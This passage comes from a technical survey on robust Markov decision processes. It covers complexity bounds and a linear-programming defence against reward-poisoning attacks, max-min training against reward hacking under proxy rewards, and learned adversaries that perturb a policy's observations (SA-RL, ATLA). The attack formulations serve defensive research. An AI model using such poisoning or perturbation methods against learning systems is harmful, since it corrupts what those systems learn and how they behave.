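This argument does not bound the time for evaluating a policy, because the adversary chooses from infinitely many transition probabilities. Only the corners of the uncertainty set matter, but there can be far too many. An ℓ∞ set around 20 equally likely successors has 184,756 corners when the limit on each change is small. Behzadian and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a polynomial bound for ℓ∞ sets follows from a theorem about turn-based games. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, by Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), explains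 that it does not follow, because the known conversion to such a game covers only (s,a)-rectangular sets and creates one move per corner.

In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues gave the first proof that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular ℓ∞ sets at a fixed discount factor. Their proof tracks transfers of probability between pairs of successors, and $n$ successors form only about $n^2$ pairs. They measure progress by the position of the leading binary digit in certain sums and differences, and prove that only polynomially many positions are possible. They want exact values because value iteration bounds the error by a fixed amount, which may be larger than the optimal value when that value is small.

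### A linear program for evaluating one policy

In April, Suilen and Pérez (2026) published a more general result in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*. They allow any (s,a)-rectangular set described by a list of linear inequalities, which includes ℓ1, ℓ∞ and interval sets. Earlier work assumed that the input lists every corner of the set, and showed that the problem is then no harder than certain stochastic games.

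For a fixed policy, let $D_sp\le b_s$ be the limits on the transition probabilities of its action at state $s$, including the requirement that they form a probability distribution. Replacing the adversary's minimum with its dual gives

$$\max_{v,\,y}\ \sum_s v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le r(s)-b_s^\top y_s,\quad -D_s^\top y_s=\gamma v,\quad y_s\ge0 .$$

This is linear in $v$ and $y$ together, and its solution is the policy's worst-case value at every state. Anyone with a linear-programming solver can therefore check a defender's claim that a policy guarantees a certain return. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given return is in NP, meaning that a proposed policy is quick to check.

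Using this program for the evaluation step makes robust policy iteration polynomial at a fixed discount factor. This doesn't make it strongly polynomial, because the time to solve a general linear program may depend on how many digits its coefficients have.

### Zhong and Ye's running-time bound

In October 2026, Zhong and Ye returned to policy iteration inside the evaluation step, and bounded the number of operations for many sets at once. At a fixed discount factor, their bound is

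$$O\big((A-S+1)\,[\,(1+G)(S^3+C_{\mathrm{in}})+C_{\mathrm{out}}\,]\big).$$

| Term | What it counts | Size for ℓ1 and interval sets |
|---|---|---|
| $A-S+1$ | Policies the algorithm evaluates | $A-S+1$ |
| $1+G$ | Rounds of the adversary's policy iteration in one evaluation | At most about $2S$ |
| $S^3$ | Solving one system of equations for the values | $S^3$ |
| $C_{\mathrm{in}}$ | Finding the worst probabilities for one action per state | About $S^2$ |
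| $C_{\mathrm{out}}$ | Finding them for every action, to improve the policy | About $AS$ |

The full bound also multiplies both $A-S$ and $G$ by $T_\gamma$, which is a constant when the discount factor is fixed.

$G$ depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. With an ℓ1 or interval set, the adversary's best choice depends only on how the successors rank by value, so the adversary can make a mistake only if its current values put two states in the wrong order. The size of the resulting error depends on how far apart the two states' true values are. Zhong and Ye track the largest true difference between any two misordered states. It at least halves every $T_\gamma$ rounds, so it keeps dropping into a lower power-of-two band, such as from between 4 and 8 to between 2 and 4. The values of $S$ states have up to $S(S-1)/2$ positive differences, but these occupy at most $2S-3$ bands. For example,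 the values 0, 1 and 4 have differences of 1, 3 and 4, which lie in three bands. The tracked difference is always one of these differences or zero, so it must be zero once it has dropped below the lowest occupied band.

For ℓ1 and interval sets, the total is therefore proportional to $(A-S+1)(S^4+AS)$. A second paper by Asadi's group, from May 2026, had implied a bound of about $A(S^6\log^2S+AS)$ for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets. With weighted ℓ1 or Wasserstein sets, the adversary's choice also depends on the cost of moving probability, so ranking the successors no longer determines that choice. For these sets, $G$ can grow like $S^4$, and the bound contains $S^7$.

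### One exact linear program for the whole problem

Zhong and Ye also answer the question about convex formulations by writing a full run of policy iteration as a single linear program, with one block of variables for each round. Each block contains the current policy, its worst-case values, the value of each action, and a marker that is 1 for each of the best actions and 0 for the others.

Two obstacles remain: "pick the best action" is not a linear constraint, and a linear program has only one objective. To handle the first, the method computes a number $\varepsilon$ from the input such that any action that isn't among the best is worse by at least $\varepsilon$. If $w$ is the best worth at a state, $t$ is an action's worth and $z$ is that action's marker, the constraint $z\ge1-(w-t)/\varepsilon$ forces $z$ to 1 for a best action and lets it be 0 for any other. Minimising the sum of the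 markers then sets the markers of all other actions to 0.

For the second, they give each step its own objective and add the objectives together, with weights so different in size that no gain in a later step can make up for a loss in an earlier one. The solver must then carry out the steps in order. The final block contains the optimal robust values, and the program's solutions include every optimal memoryless policy, randomised or deterministic.

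At a fixed discount factor, this program has polynomial size, but it is a theoretical tool. The two-state machine needs 88 blocks and 439 weighted objectives, and the largest weight is $W^{438}$, where $W$ is itself a large whole number. With 1,000 states, ten actions each and dense ℓ1 sets, the program would have on the order of ten trillion variables. It is useful because any better algorithm for linear programs of this form also gives a better algorithm for robust MDPs.

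### Limits of the exact results

All these bounds treat the discount factor as fixed. $T_\gamma$ is 29 at $\gamma=0.9$, but 528 at 0.99 and 7,598 at 0.999. A discount factor written with twenty nines after the decimal point makes $T_\gamma$ larger than $10^{20}$, so the running time can be exponential in the length of the input. Policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds even on ordinary MDPs when the discount factor is part of the input. Linear programming still solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial algorithm that solves robust MDPs exactly for every discount factor.

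Suilen and Pérez show that such an algorithm would settle the old question of whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token forever along the arrows of a map, each choosing the next arrow at their own positions. Every position has a number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. A known construction turns this into a game with discounted rewards and a discount factor very close to 1. That game is a robust MDP in which the defender has only one action at each of the opponent's positions, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the opponent's moves. Since 2017, algorithms have solved parity games in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but much more slowly than an exponential, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

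Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, narrowed the gap in October. Their algorithm finds the fixed point of any map that shrinks largest differences, as the robust update does once the values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It keeps a box that contains the answer and trims an eighth off every side in each round. To decide which end of a side to trim, it solves problems with half as many coordinates and combines many weak answers by voting. For $S$ states and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of steps is at most

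$$\left(\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2S}$$

for some constant $C$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is now inside a logarithm, which helps when $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1. At $\gamma=0.9$ and an accuracy of 0.01, the formula gives about $10^{40}$ steps for 1,000 states even if $C$ is 1, while value iteration needs a few dozen rounds.

When the two October papers appeared, it was still an open question whether a polynomial algorithm exists, but this area is moving fast. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems that month. Soleymani and Farina list several of them that give quasipolynomial algorithms for related games.

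Fixing the discount factor doesn't make every uncertainty set easy either. Zhong and Ye take an arbitrary linear program, minimising $c^\top x$ over a bounded region, and build a robust MDP with one state, one action and $\gamma=1/2$. The adversary picks $x$ from the region and the defender receives $c^\top x/2$ at every step, so the worst-case return is the minimum of $c^\top x$. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities would therefore give one for all linear programs. Whether such an algorithm exists for linear programs is one of the problems for the next century that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed in 1998. The bounds for ℓ1, interval and Wasserstein sets don't require solving this problem, because those sets have special structure.

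For s-rectangular sets in general, the optimum can be irrational, which rules out an exact linear program like Zhong and Ye's. Suilen and Pérez prove only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide whether some policy reaches a given return under such a set. An algorithm that stays within that memory limit could still take exponential time.

### What the bounds mean for a large state space

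The exact bounds are a poor guide to how long a real computation takes. With 1,000 states, ten actions each, ℓ1 sets and $\gamma=0.9$, substituting $T_\gamma$ back into Zhong and Ye's formula gives about $1.5\times10^{19}$ operations. One round of robust value iteration takes roughly ten million, so 44 rounds take less than half a billion and reduce the error a hundredfold. The larger figure is an upper bound on computing an exact answer in the worst case, and the machine example stayed far below its own bound.

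For many s-rectangular sets, Ho and colleagues find that their robust algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the same MDP without an adversary. So a designer with enough compute to sweep repeatedly over all the states of an ordinary MDP can usually make the policy robust too. Ho and colleagues also describe a shortcut by Derman and colleagues that takes almost the same time as solving the ordinary MDP. The shortcut works only for small uncertainty sets, and the policy may be too cautious because the adversary can use "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to 1.

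Every method in this section stores a value for each state. A robot with ten joints, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, has $10^{20}$ states, which is too many to list. A neural network can estimate values for states not visited during training, but the proofs above require a correct update at every state. An error in the network's estimate for one state can spread to others, and the convergence rate and guaranteed return may not hold.

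## Defending against tampered rewards with a single linear program

An adversary that changes only the rewards has a simpler problem than one that changes transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the adversary cannot alter the weights. Changing transition probabilities changes which states the process visits, so the adversary's best response depends on the values of many states at once.

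### Occupancy measures

Those weights are the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\psi_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying the return by the same factor gives the policy's score,

$$\rho(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\psi_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)=\langle\psi_\pi,R\rangle .$$

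In the three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that reaches Good with probability 0.8 spends a 0.379 share of its discounted time there. Only leaving Good earns a reward, so the score is 0.379 and the return is 3.79, as before.

The score is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's action probabilities, because a different action at one state changes how often the policy visits the others. The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of

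$$\sum_a\psi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s',a',s)\,\psi(s',a')\qquad\text{for every } s,$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. These equations balance the time spent at a state against the flow into it. Dividing $\psi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the policy. Finding the best policy for known rewards is therefore a linear program over $\psi$, the dual of the one over state values.

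### The attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use this linearity against an adversary that tampers with the rewards before training. The adversary knows the whole MDP, including the true rewards $\bar R$, and wants the defender to adopt a deterministic target policy $\pi_\dagger$. It looks for the smallest change that makes the target better than every other deterministic policy by a margin $\epsilon_\dagger$:

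$$\min_R\ \|R-\bar R\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi_\dagger,R)\ge\rho(\pi,R)+\epsilon_\dagger\ \text{ for all }\pi\ne\pi_\dagger .$$

There are exponentially many deterministic policies, but the adversary only has to compare the target with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. The attack requires every policy to visit every state sometimes. If the target never visited a state, changing its action there would not change the score, so the target could not outscore that neighbour by any margin.

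The defender receives the tampered rewards $\hat R$ and the correct transition probabilities. It knows how the adversary chooses its changes, but it isn't told the true rewards, the margin or the target policy. It can find the target policy by solving the MDP with $\hat R$. An ordinary learner would also maximise $\hat R$, and would adopt the resulting policy.

One of the paper's examples has a single state in which only three actions matter. These actions, A, B and C, have true rewards of 10, 9 and 3. The adversary wants the defender to play C, so it makes C's reward exceed the others by a margin of at least 1. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this lowers A and B to 7 and raises C to 8.

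### Removing the inner problem

For each state $s$ and each action $a$ that the target doesn't take there, let $d_{sa}$ be the occupancy measure of the neighbour that plays $a$ at $s$, minus that of the target. The adversary's constraints are then

$$\langle d_{sa},R\rangle\le-\epsilon_\dagger ,$$

so it is looking for the point nearest to $\bar R$ in a region with flat faces. The step from that nearest point back to $\bar R$ must be a non-negative combination of the directions perpendicular to the faces it touches. The reward functions that would have led to $\hat R$ are therefore exactly

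$$R=\hat R+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{sa}\,d_{sa},\qquad \alpha_{sa}\ge0 ,$$

where $\Theta$ contains the pairs whose neighbour trails the target by exactly $\epsilon_\dagger$ under the tampered rewards.

In the one-state example, the observed rewards of A and B are both 1 below C's, so the true rewards must be $7+\alpha_A$, $7+\alpha_B$ and $8-\alpha_A-\alpha_B$. The actual values are $\alpha_A=3$ and $\alpha_B=2$, but the defender can't rule out values in the thousands, or $\alpha_A=\alpha_B=0$, which would mean no tampering.

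The defender wants the policy with the highest score under the worst of these candidates. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the score under a candidate is

$$\rho(\pi,R)=\rho(\pi,\hat R)+\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{sa}\,\langle d_{sa},\psi_\pi\rangle .$$

The inner products are fixed numbers, and the inner problem minimises over the $\alpha_{sa}$. If any inner product is negative, raising its $\alpha_{sa}$ lowers the score without limit. If none is negative, the minimum is at $\alpha=0$, where the score equals the tampered score. The inner problem thus has only two possible answers, minus infinity and $\rho(\pi,\hat R)$, and the defender can exclude the first by adding constraints:

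$$\max_\psi\ \langle\psi,\hat R\rangle\quad\text{subject to the flow equations, }\ \psi\ge0,\ \text{ and }\ \langle d_{sa},\psi\rangle\ge0\ \text{ for } (s,a)\in\Theta .$$

This is a single linear program because the defender can compute every $d_{sa}$ in advance from the transition probabilities. It always has a solution, because a policy that never takes the target's action in any state has no overlap with the target's occupancy measure, so none of its inner products can be negative.

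For A, B and C, the constraints require the policy to play A and B each at least as often as C. The best such policy plays all three equally often, and its tampered and true scores are both 7.33, while always playing C has a true score of 3.

Since the true rewards are among the candidates, the policy's true score is at least its tampered score, which the defender can calculate. No other policy has a higher guaranteed score. Banihashem and colleagues computed the defence for a problem with 100 states and two actions in 1.83 seconds on average, using a laptop with a 2.4 GHz processor. Computing the attack took 0.13 seconds.

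### The four-state chain

Their main example has four states in a row, $s_0$ to $s_3$, and two actions, left and right. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to one of the other three states at random. The true reward is −2.5 at $s_0$, 0.5 at $s_1$ and $s_2$, and −0.5 at $s_3$, regardless of the action. The process starts at $s_0$ with $\gamma=0.99$, so the best policy moves to the middle and alternates between $s_1$ and $s_2$.

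The adversary wants the policy to go right everywhere, which leaves it at $s_3$ most of the time. With a margin of 0.1, the adversary raises the reward for going right at $s_3$ from −0.5 to 0.19 and makes smaller changes at $s_1$ and $s_2$. The defender assumes the margin is at most 0.2. Its policy goes right everywhere except at $s_2$, where it goes left with probability 0.94.

| Policy | Score under the true rewards | Score under the tampered rewards |
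|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true rewards | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Adversary's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The paper's figure caption swaps the target's two scores. The table next to it is right, since the stated transition probabilities give the target a score of −0.42 under the true rewards. Without the defence, the attack would have lowered the score by 0.76. The defence recovers 0.45 of that, and its true score equals the guaranteed one.

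### When the target policy would have been better

A defender that suspects tampering where there was none gives up some reward. If 7, 7 and 8 were the true rewards for A, B and C, the even mixture would earn 7.33 instead of 8. The target earns $8-\alpha_A-\alpha_B$ in this example, so the defence is worse only if $\alpha_A+\alpha_B$ is below 2/3.

The defence can lose by much more when actions affect later states. Changing the target's action at $s$ may make the process spend longer in state-action pairs where the target already spends most of its time. The target then has a positive inner product with $d_{sa}$. If this inner product is larger than the defence's, increasing $\alpha_{sa}$ raises the target's true score faster than the defence's. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence can then score arbitrarily far below the target under some true rewards consistent with $\hat R$.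 The defence still has its guaranteed minimum score, but the guarantee does not limit how much better another policy would have done.

They also prove a better bound for MDPs in which actions do not affect transitions. The defence's loss relative to the best policy is at most half the target's, plus a term proportional to the margin times the number of states, or a similar multiple of the margin if that is larger. In general, no defence can improve substantially on the factor of one half.

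### How much depends on the adversary's thrift

The candidate set exists only because the adversary minimises a known cost. In a later version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) analyse cases where the defender knows less or the cost has a different form.

| What the defender knows about the adversary's cost | Guaranteed minimum score | Computing the best defence |
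|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Not applicable |
| It is the largest single change (ℓ∞) | None in some MDPs | NP-hard |
| It is some ℓp norm with finite $p$, but not which | Yes | NP-hard |
| It is the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm | Yes | Convex problem |

An ℓ∞ cost depends only on the largest change, so smaller changes add nothing to it, and the defender may learn little about the true rewards from the tampered ones. If the cost is an unknown ℓp norm, the defender can instead use the best policy that never takes the target's action. That policy's true score is also at least its tampered score. In the one-state example, it plays A or B and is guaranteed a score of 7, slightly less than 7.33.

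An adversary that knows about the defence can defeat it by departing slightly from the minimum. Suppose it lowers A to 6.9 instead of 7 and leaves the rest of its attack unchanged. This raises the quantity it is meant to minimise from 6.16 to 6.21. Now only B trails C by the smallest gap, so the linear program ignores A and mixes B and C equally. The defender computes a guaranteed score of 7.5, but the true score is 6. The guarantee is therefore worth little against a real attacker that knows about the defence, unless something forces the attacker to minimise exactly.

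Random errors are less damaging. Banihashem and colleagues added noise to the rewards in a 9-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, averaging 100 runs per setting. The defence consistently scored higher than the target policy. Noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because it hid some of the pairs in $\Theta$. Counting gaps within 0.1 of the smallest one, instead of within 0.0001, helped in noisy runs but could lower the score without noise. The method assumes that the defender knows the transition probabilities exactly, and errors in them should cause similar trouble because the defender uses them to compute the gaps.

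The defender also needs an upper bound $\epsilon_D$ on the margin. If the adversary tampered and its margin is within the bound, the smallest gap under $\hat R$ equals the margin, so the defender can compute the margin from $\hat R$. If the smallest gap exceeds $\epsilon_D$, the defender concludes that nobody tampered and adopts the target policy. With a bound of 2 in the one-state example, an adversary could get the policy it wanted by using a margin of 2.5, which raises its attack cost from 6.16 to 7.38. Removing the bound prevents this, but the defender then gives up some reward to protect itself even when the rewards are genuine.

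In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn this parameter over $T$ rounds against an adaptive attacker. Their algorithm's total shortfall compared with always using the best parameter in hindsight grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

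Rewards can also be wrong because the designer couldn't write down what they wanted. The designer then trains on a proxy, such as traffic speed instead of commuting time. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true score than a reference policy the designer already had. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) let an adversary choose the true reward from all reward functions whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits.

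As with tampering, the inner problem has an explicit solution. Let $Q$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and do the same for the true reward. Let $L=\psi_\pi/\psi_{\text{ref}}$, which says how many times more often the new policy visits each pair than the reference does. The new policy's score is then the average of $L\cdot R$ under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues minimise it with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting both factors into uncorrelated parts is quicker:

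$$L=1+bQ+W,\qquad R=rQ+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U .$$

Here $b$ is the new policy's proxy score, $W$ is the part of its changed behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for, and $U$ is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. The adversary controls only $U$, which must have mean 0 and variance 1. It does most harm by pointing $U$ directly against $W$, so the worst score is

$$r\,b-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-b^2},$$

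where $\chi^2$ is the variance of $L$ under the reference policy. If the true reward is among the candidates, the policy improves on the reference by at least this much, in units of the true reward's standard deviation.

For example, suppose the reference policy divides its time equally among four situations, with proxy rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and let $r=0.8$. A policy that divides its time equally between the first two situations and a policy that spends all its time in the first both have a proxy score of 1. Their worst-case scores are 0.8 and −0.05 respectively, because the true reward might be low in the first situation and high in the second. An earlier method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), subtracts a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy score. It therefore penalises both policies, even though the one that uses both situations differs from the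 reference only in proportion to the proxy reward.

The worst-case score is a concave function of the occupancy measure, so for a small MDP the outer problem is convex, though no longer linear. In larger problems, Liu and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart, estimate $L$ from its output, and update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Robustness depends heavily on the estimate of $L$. ORPO's original code trained this second network too little, and its policies kept visiting places where the reference policy rarely or never goes. Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, so the worst case is again minus infinity. Training the second network for longer made ORPO itself more robust.

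They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering grid and a language-model task, with five training runs each. It had the highest worst-case scores and stayed competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the method, because the method optimises that score directly. The scores also leave out runs that reached places the reference policy never reached, where the real worst case has no lower limit. A fairer test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations, without retraining the policies. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the max-min policies had higher average scores and lower variance than ORPO over a wide range of correlations.

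A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves the adversary fewer options and shows which weights would do the most damage. It had the best worst-case scores when the assumption held, but did less well when the true reward included features missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of pandemic measures.

The designer still has to choose $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The values they kept were between 0.3 and 0.9. This does not measure the actual correlation, and the guarantee may fail if it is lower than the chosen value. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends max-min training to objectives that need not be linear in the occupancy measure, such as how evenly a policy explores its states, and includes uncertain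 rewards as the linear special case.

### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

If the candidate rewards form a convex set, a defender that stores a probability for each action in each state gets the same score whether it or the adversary moves first. Sion's theorem applies because the score is linear in the rewards and in the occupancy measure, and the possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set. In the one-state example, the least favourable candidate has $\alpha_A=\alpha_B=1/3$, which makes all three actions worth 7.33, so a defender that knew these were the true rewards could not earn more than the even mixture does.

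Sion's theorem generally does not cover neural network policies. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, replace the concavity it requires with a weaker property. They show that any two policies can be joined by a continuous path along which the score never drops below the lower of the two endpoints, and that the same path works for every reward function. A minimax theorem from the 1990s then gives

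$$\sup_\theta\min_{R\in C}\rho(\pi_\theta,R)=\min_{R\in C}\sup_\theta\rho(\pi_\theta,R)$$

for network weights $\theta$ and any closed, bounded, convex set $C$ of rewards.

The path comes from averaging occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. Suppose one policy collects a reward of 1 by playing $a$ at two states in a row. Another collects 1 at once by playing $b$ at the first state, and would also play $b$ at the second, where $b$ earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that earns 0.75, less than either. Averaging their occupancy measures gives more weight at each state to the policy that visits it more often. Only the first policy reaches the second state, so the averaged policy always plays $a$ there and earns 1.

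Zeng and colleagues apply the theorem to the reward-tampering problem, but they assume bounded rewards. This changes the problem slightly, because the $\alpha_{sa}$ can't grow without limit, so a negative inner product no longer makes the worst case infinitely bad. The conditions on the network are more restrictive. Its layers must get narrower from first to last, and the first must have at least twice as many units as the MDP has states. A network that wide can represent essentially any policy, so the theorem has little bearing on the networks people actually train. For the ten-jointed robot with $10^{20}$ states, the first layer would need at least $2\times10^{20}$ units.

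## Training the adversary by reinforcement learning

Unlike an adversary that only changes rewards, one that interferes while the policy is running has to plan ahead, as the defender does. But once the defender's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP and can use any reinforcement-learning algorithm to look for its best response.

### The adversary's MDP

McMahan and colleagues construct this MDP by splitting each time step into four moves, one for each thing the adversary can corrupt.

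| The adversary knows | It chooses | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A replacement state | The environment produces an observation |
| Also the observation | A replacement observation | The policy draws an action |
| Also the action | A replacement action | The environment produces a reward |
| Also the reward | A replacement reward | The process moves to its next state |

The left column gives the states of the adversary's MDP and the middle column gives its actions. The policy is now part of the environment because, when fixed, it only supplies probabilities, as the rest of the environment does. The adversary receives its reward after the fourth move. If it is purely hostile, this reward is the negative of the defender's. Since four moves make one step of the original process, the discount factor per move is $\gamma^{1/4}$, which is 0.974 for $\gamma=0.9$.

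An optimal strategy in this MDP is the most damaging attack on the policy. If the set of possible rewards is finite, the adversary can compute this attack in time polynomial in the size of the original MDP. An adversary that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the policy can learn to attack by tampering with real runs and observing the results. If the policy remembers earlier steps, the adversary's states must include that memory.

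The adversary needs to plan because the worst attack may begin with a step that looks harmless. Suppose a robot on a path earns 1 per step, so its return is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. With a false observation, the adversary can make the robot either stumble, which halves the reward for that step, or step sideways onto a ledge, which doesn't reduce the reward. The robot would normally step back from the ledge, but a second false observation makes it walk off the edge and earn nothing from then on.

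An adversary that judges each action by the return the robot would usually get afterwards rates stumbling at 9.5 and stepping onto the ledge at 10. It makes the robot stumble at every step, which reduces the return to 5. An adversary that solves its MDP sends the robot onto the ledge and then off it, which reduces the return to 1. Wang uses a step-by-step attack like the first, arguing that learning the optimal attack takes too long and that attackers generally can't access the training environment.

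### Defending a policy that sees the true state

If the adversary cannot falsify observations, the two parties take turns in a game where each sees everything that has happened so far. When the number of steps is finite and the adversary is purely hostile, backward induction solves this game.

For attacks on actions, the algorithm starts at the last step. For each state and each action the defender might choose, it finds the replacement the adversary would pick. It then selects the action with the best result after replacement, records the value and moves back one step, where it uses the recorded values as the values of the states that follow. A polynomial-time method also exists for processes that never end, if the discount factor is fixed.

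In the ten-by-ten grid, each entry into lava reduces the return by 20, so the return of −100 under the observation attack corresponds to five entries, and the return of −160 under the action attack to eight. The action attack causes the larger loss because its adversary can move the defender into lava directly, while an adversary that controls observations has to rely on what the policy does when misled. An adversary that controls the state can put the defender in lava, but the defender walks straight out, and its return of 0 means it incurred no penalty. The defence algorithm avoids all three attacks by finding the route between the unmonitored patches.

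Backward induction does not always find the optimal defence, in the weak Stackelberg sense, against an adversary with its own goal, although McMahan and colleagues also state that it does. It misses the benefits of commitment, as in the centipede game. Suppose the adversary can let the defender reach state A, where both get 1, or divert it to state B. At B, the defender chooses between an action that gives it 0.5 and the adversary 2, and an action that gives both 0.

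Under backward induction, the defender takes the first action at B, so the adversary diverts it there. A defender that commits to the second action deters the diversion and gets a payoff of 1. Such threats don't work against a purely hostile adversary, because it gains from whatever hurts the defender.

### Why false observations make the problem hard

Backward induction chooses an action for each state separately. A defender that receives false observations cannot do this, because one observation may come from several true states and the policy must respond the same way in all of them. Even when the attack is known exactly, the defender has to solve a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which observations give only indirect evidence of the state.

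To see how this creates a hard problem, suppose a process draws a clause such as "x is true or y is false or z is true" at random from a long list, and the defender must set the clause's variables to true or false one by one. The defender gets a reward of 1 as soon as an answer makes the clause true. If the defender can see the clause, it always succeeds.

Suppose an attack hides the clause and shows only the variable's name. A memoryless policy must then give the same answer about a variable in every clause, so a deterministic one assigns each variable a single truth value. Such a policy can always succeed only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. McMahan and colleagues' hardness result for observation attacks holds even when both parties must use memoryless strategies.

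### The state-adversarial MDP

Most experiments on neural policies nevertheless use false observations, because small changes to a network's input are a well-known way to make it fail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the standard model, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. The policy acts on the report, but the environment moves on from the true state. For a fixed memoryless policy, the worst-case values satisfy

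$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the adversary's MDP, written in terms of the defender's return. Repeatedly applying its right-hand side converges to the true values, as in an ordinary MDP.

The defender's side is less convenient, because there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose the process ends after one action, action $a$ earns 1 in state X, action $b$ earns 1 in state Y, and the wrong action earns nothing. The adversary can report either state as X or Y. Always playing $a$ earns 1 from X and 0 from Y, and always playing $b$ earns 0 from X and 1 from Y, so neither policy is best from both states.

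The policy that is optimal without an adversary plays $a$ on seeing X and $b$ on seeing Y. With the adversary, it has value 0 from both states, because the adversary swaps the reports. Choosing between $a$ and $b$ by a coin toss has value 1/2 from both states, and no deterministic policy can guarantee as much.

### Alternating training with a learned adversary

A robot's sensor readings vary continuously, so a designer can't list the states and solve the equation exactly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second neural network as the adversary. This network takes the true readings as input and outputs a change to them, which the program clips to the perturbation budget. Its reward is the negative of the defender's, and the standard algorithm PPO trains it like any other policy. Training the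 adversary doesn't require access to the defender's weights.

Later papers call this attack SA-RL. Against undefended policies for four simulated robots, it lowered returns more than any of five earlier attacks. Under attack, the four-legged Ant moved backwards, and its return fell from 5,687 to −872.

The same paper introduced a defence called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). ATLA freezes the adversary, collects runs and updates the defender with PPO. It then freezes the defender and updates the adversary in the same way. A defender facing a frozen adversary has to solve a POMDP, so Zhang and colleagues also tried giving it memory with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A third version added a penalty, from their 2020 paper, on policies whose output changes sharply when an observation changes slightly.

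These are the lowest average returns they found under any attack:

| Robot and budget | No defence | Penalty alone | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant, 0.15 | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

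In Zhang and colleagues' results, the penalty beat ATLA without memory on Hopper and Walker2d, although their text says the opposite. Alternating training helped most when combined with the other two measures. It did little by itself for Ant, where the adversary has to learn to change 111 readings at once.

### Splitting the attack between a director and an actor

False readings can harm the defender only by changing its actions, and a policy usually has far fewer action variables than readings. In an Atari game, for instance, the adversary would have to choose a change for every pixel to influence which of at most 18 actions the policy takes.

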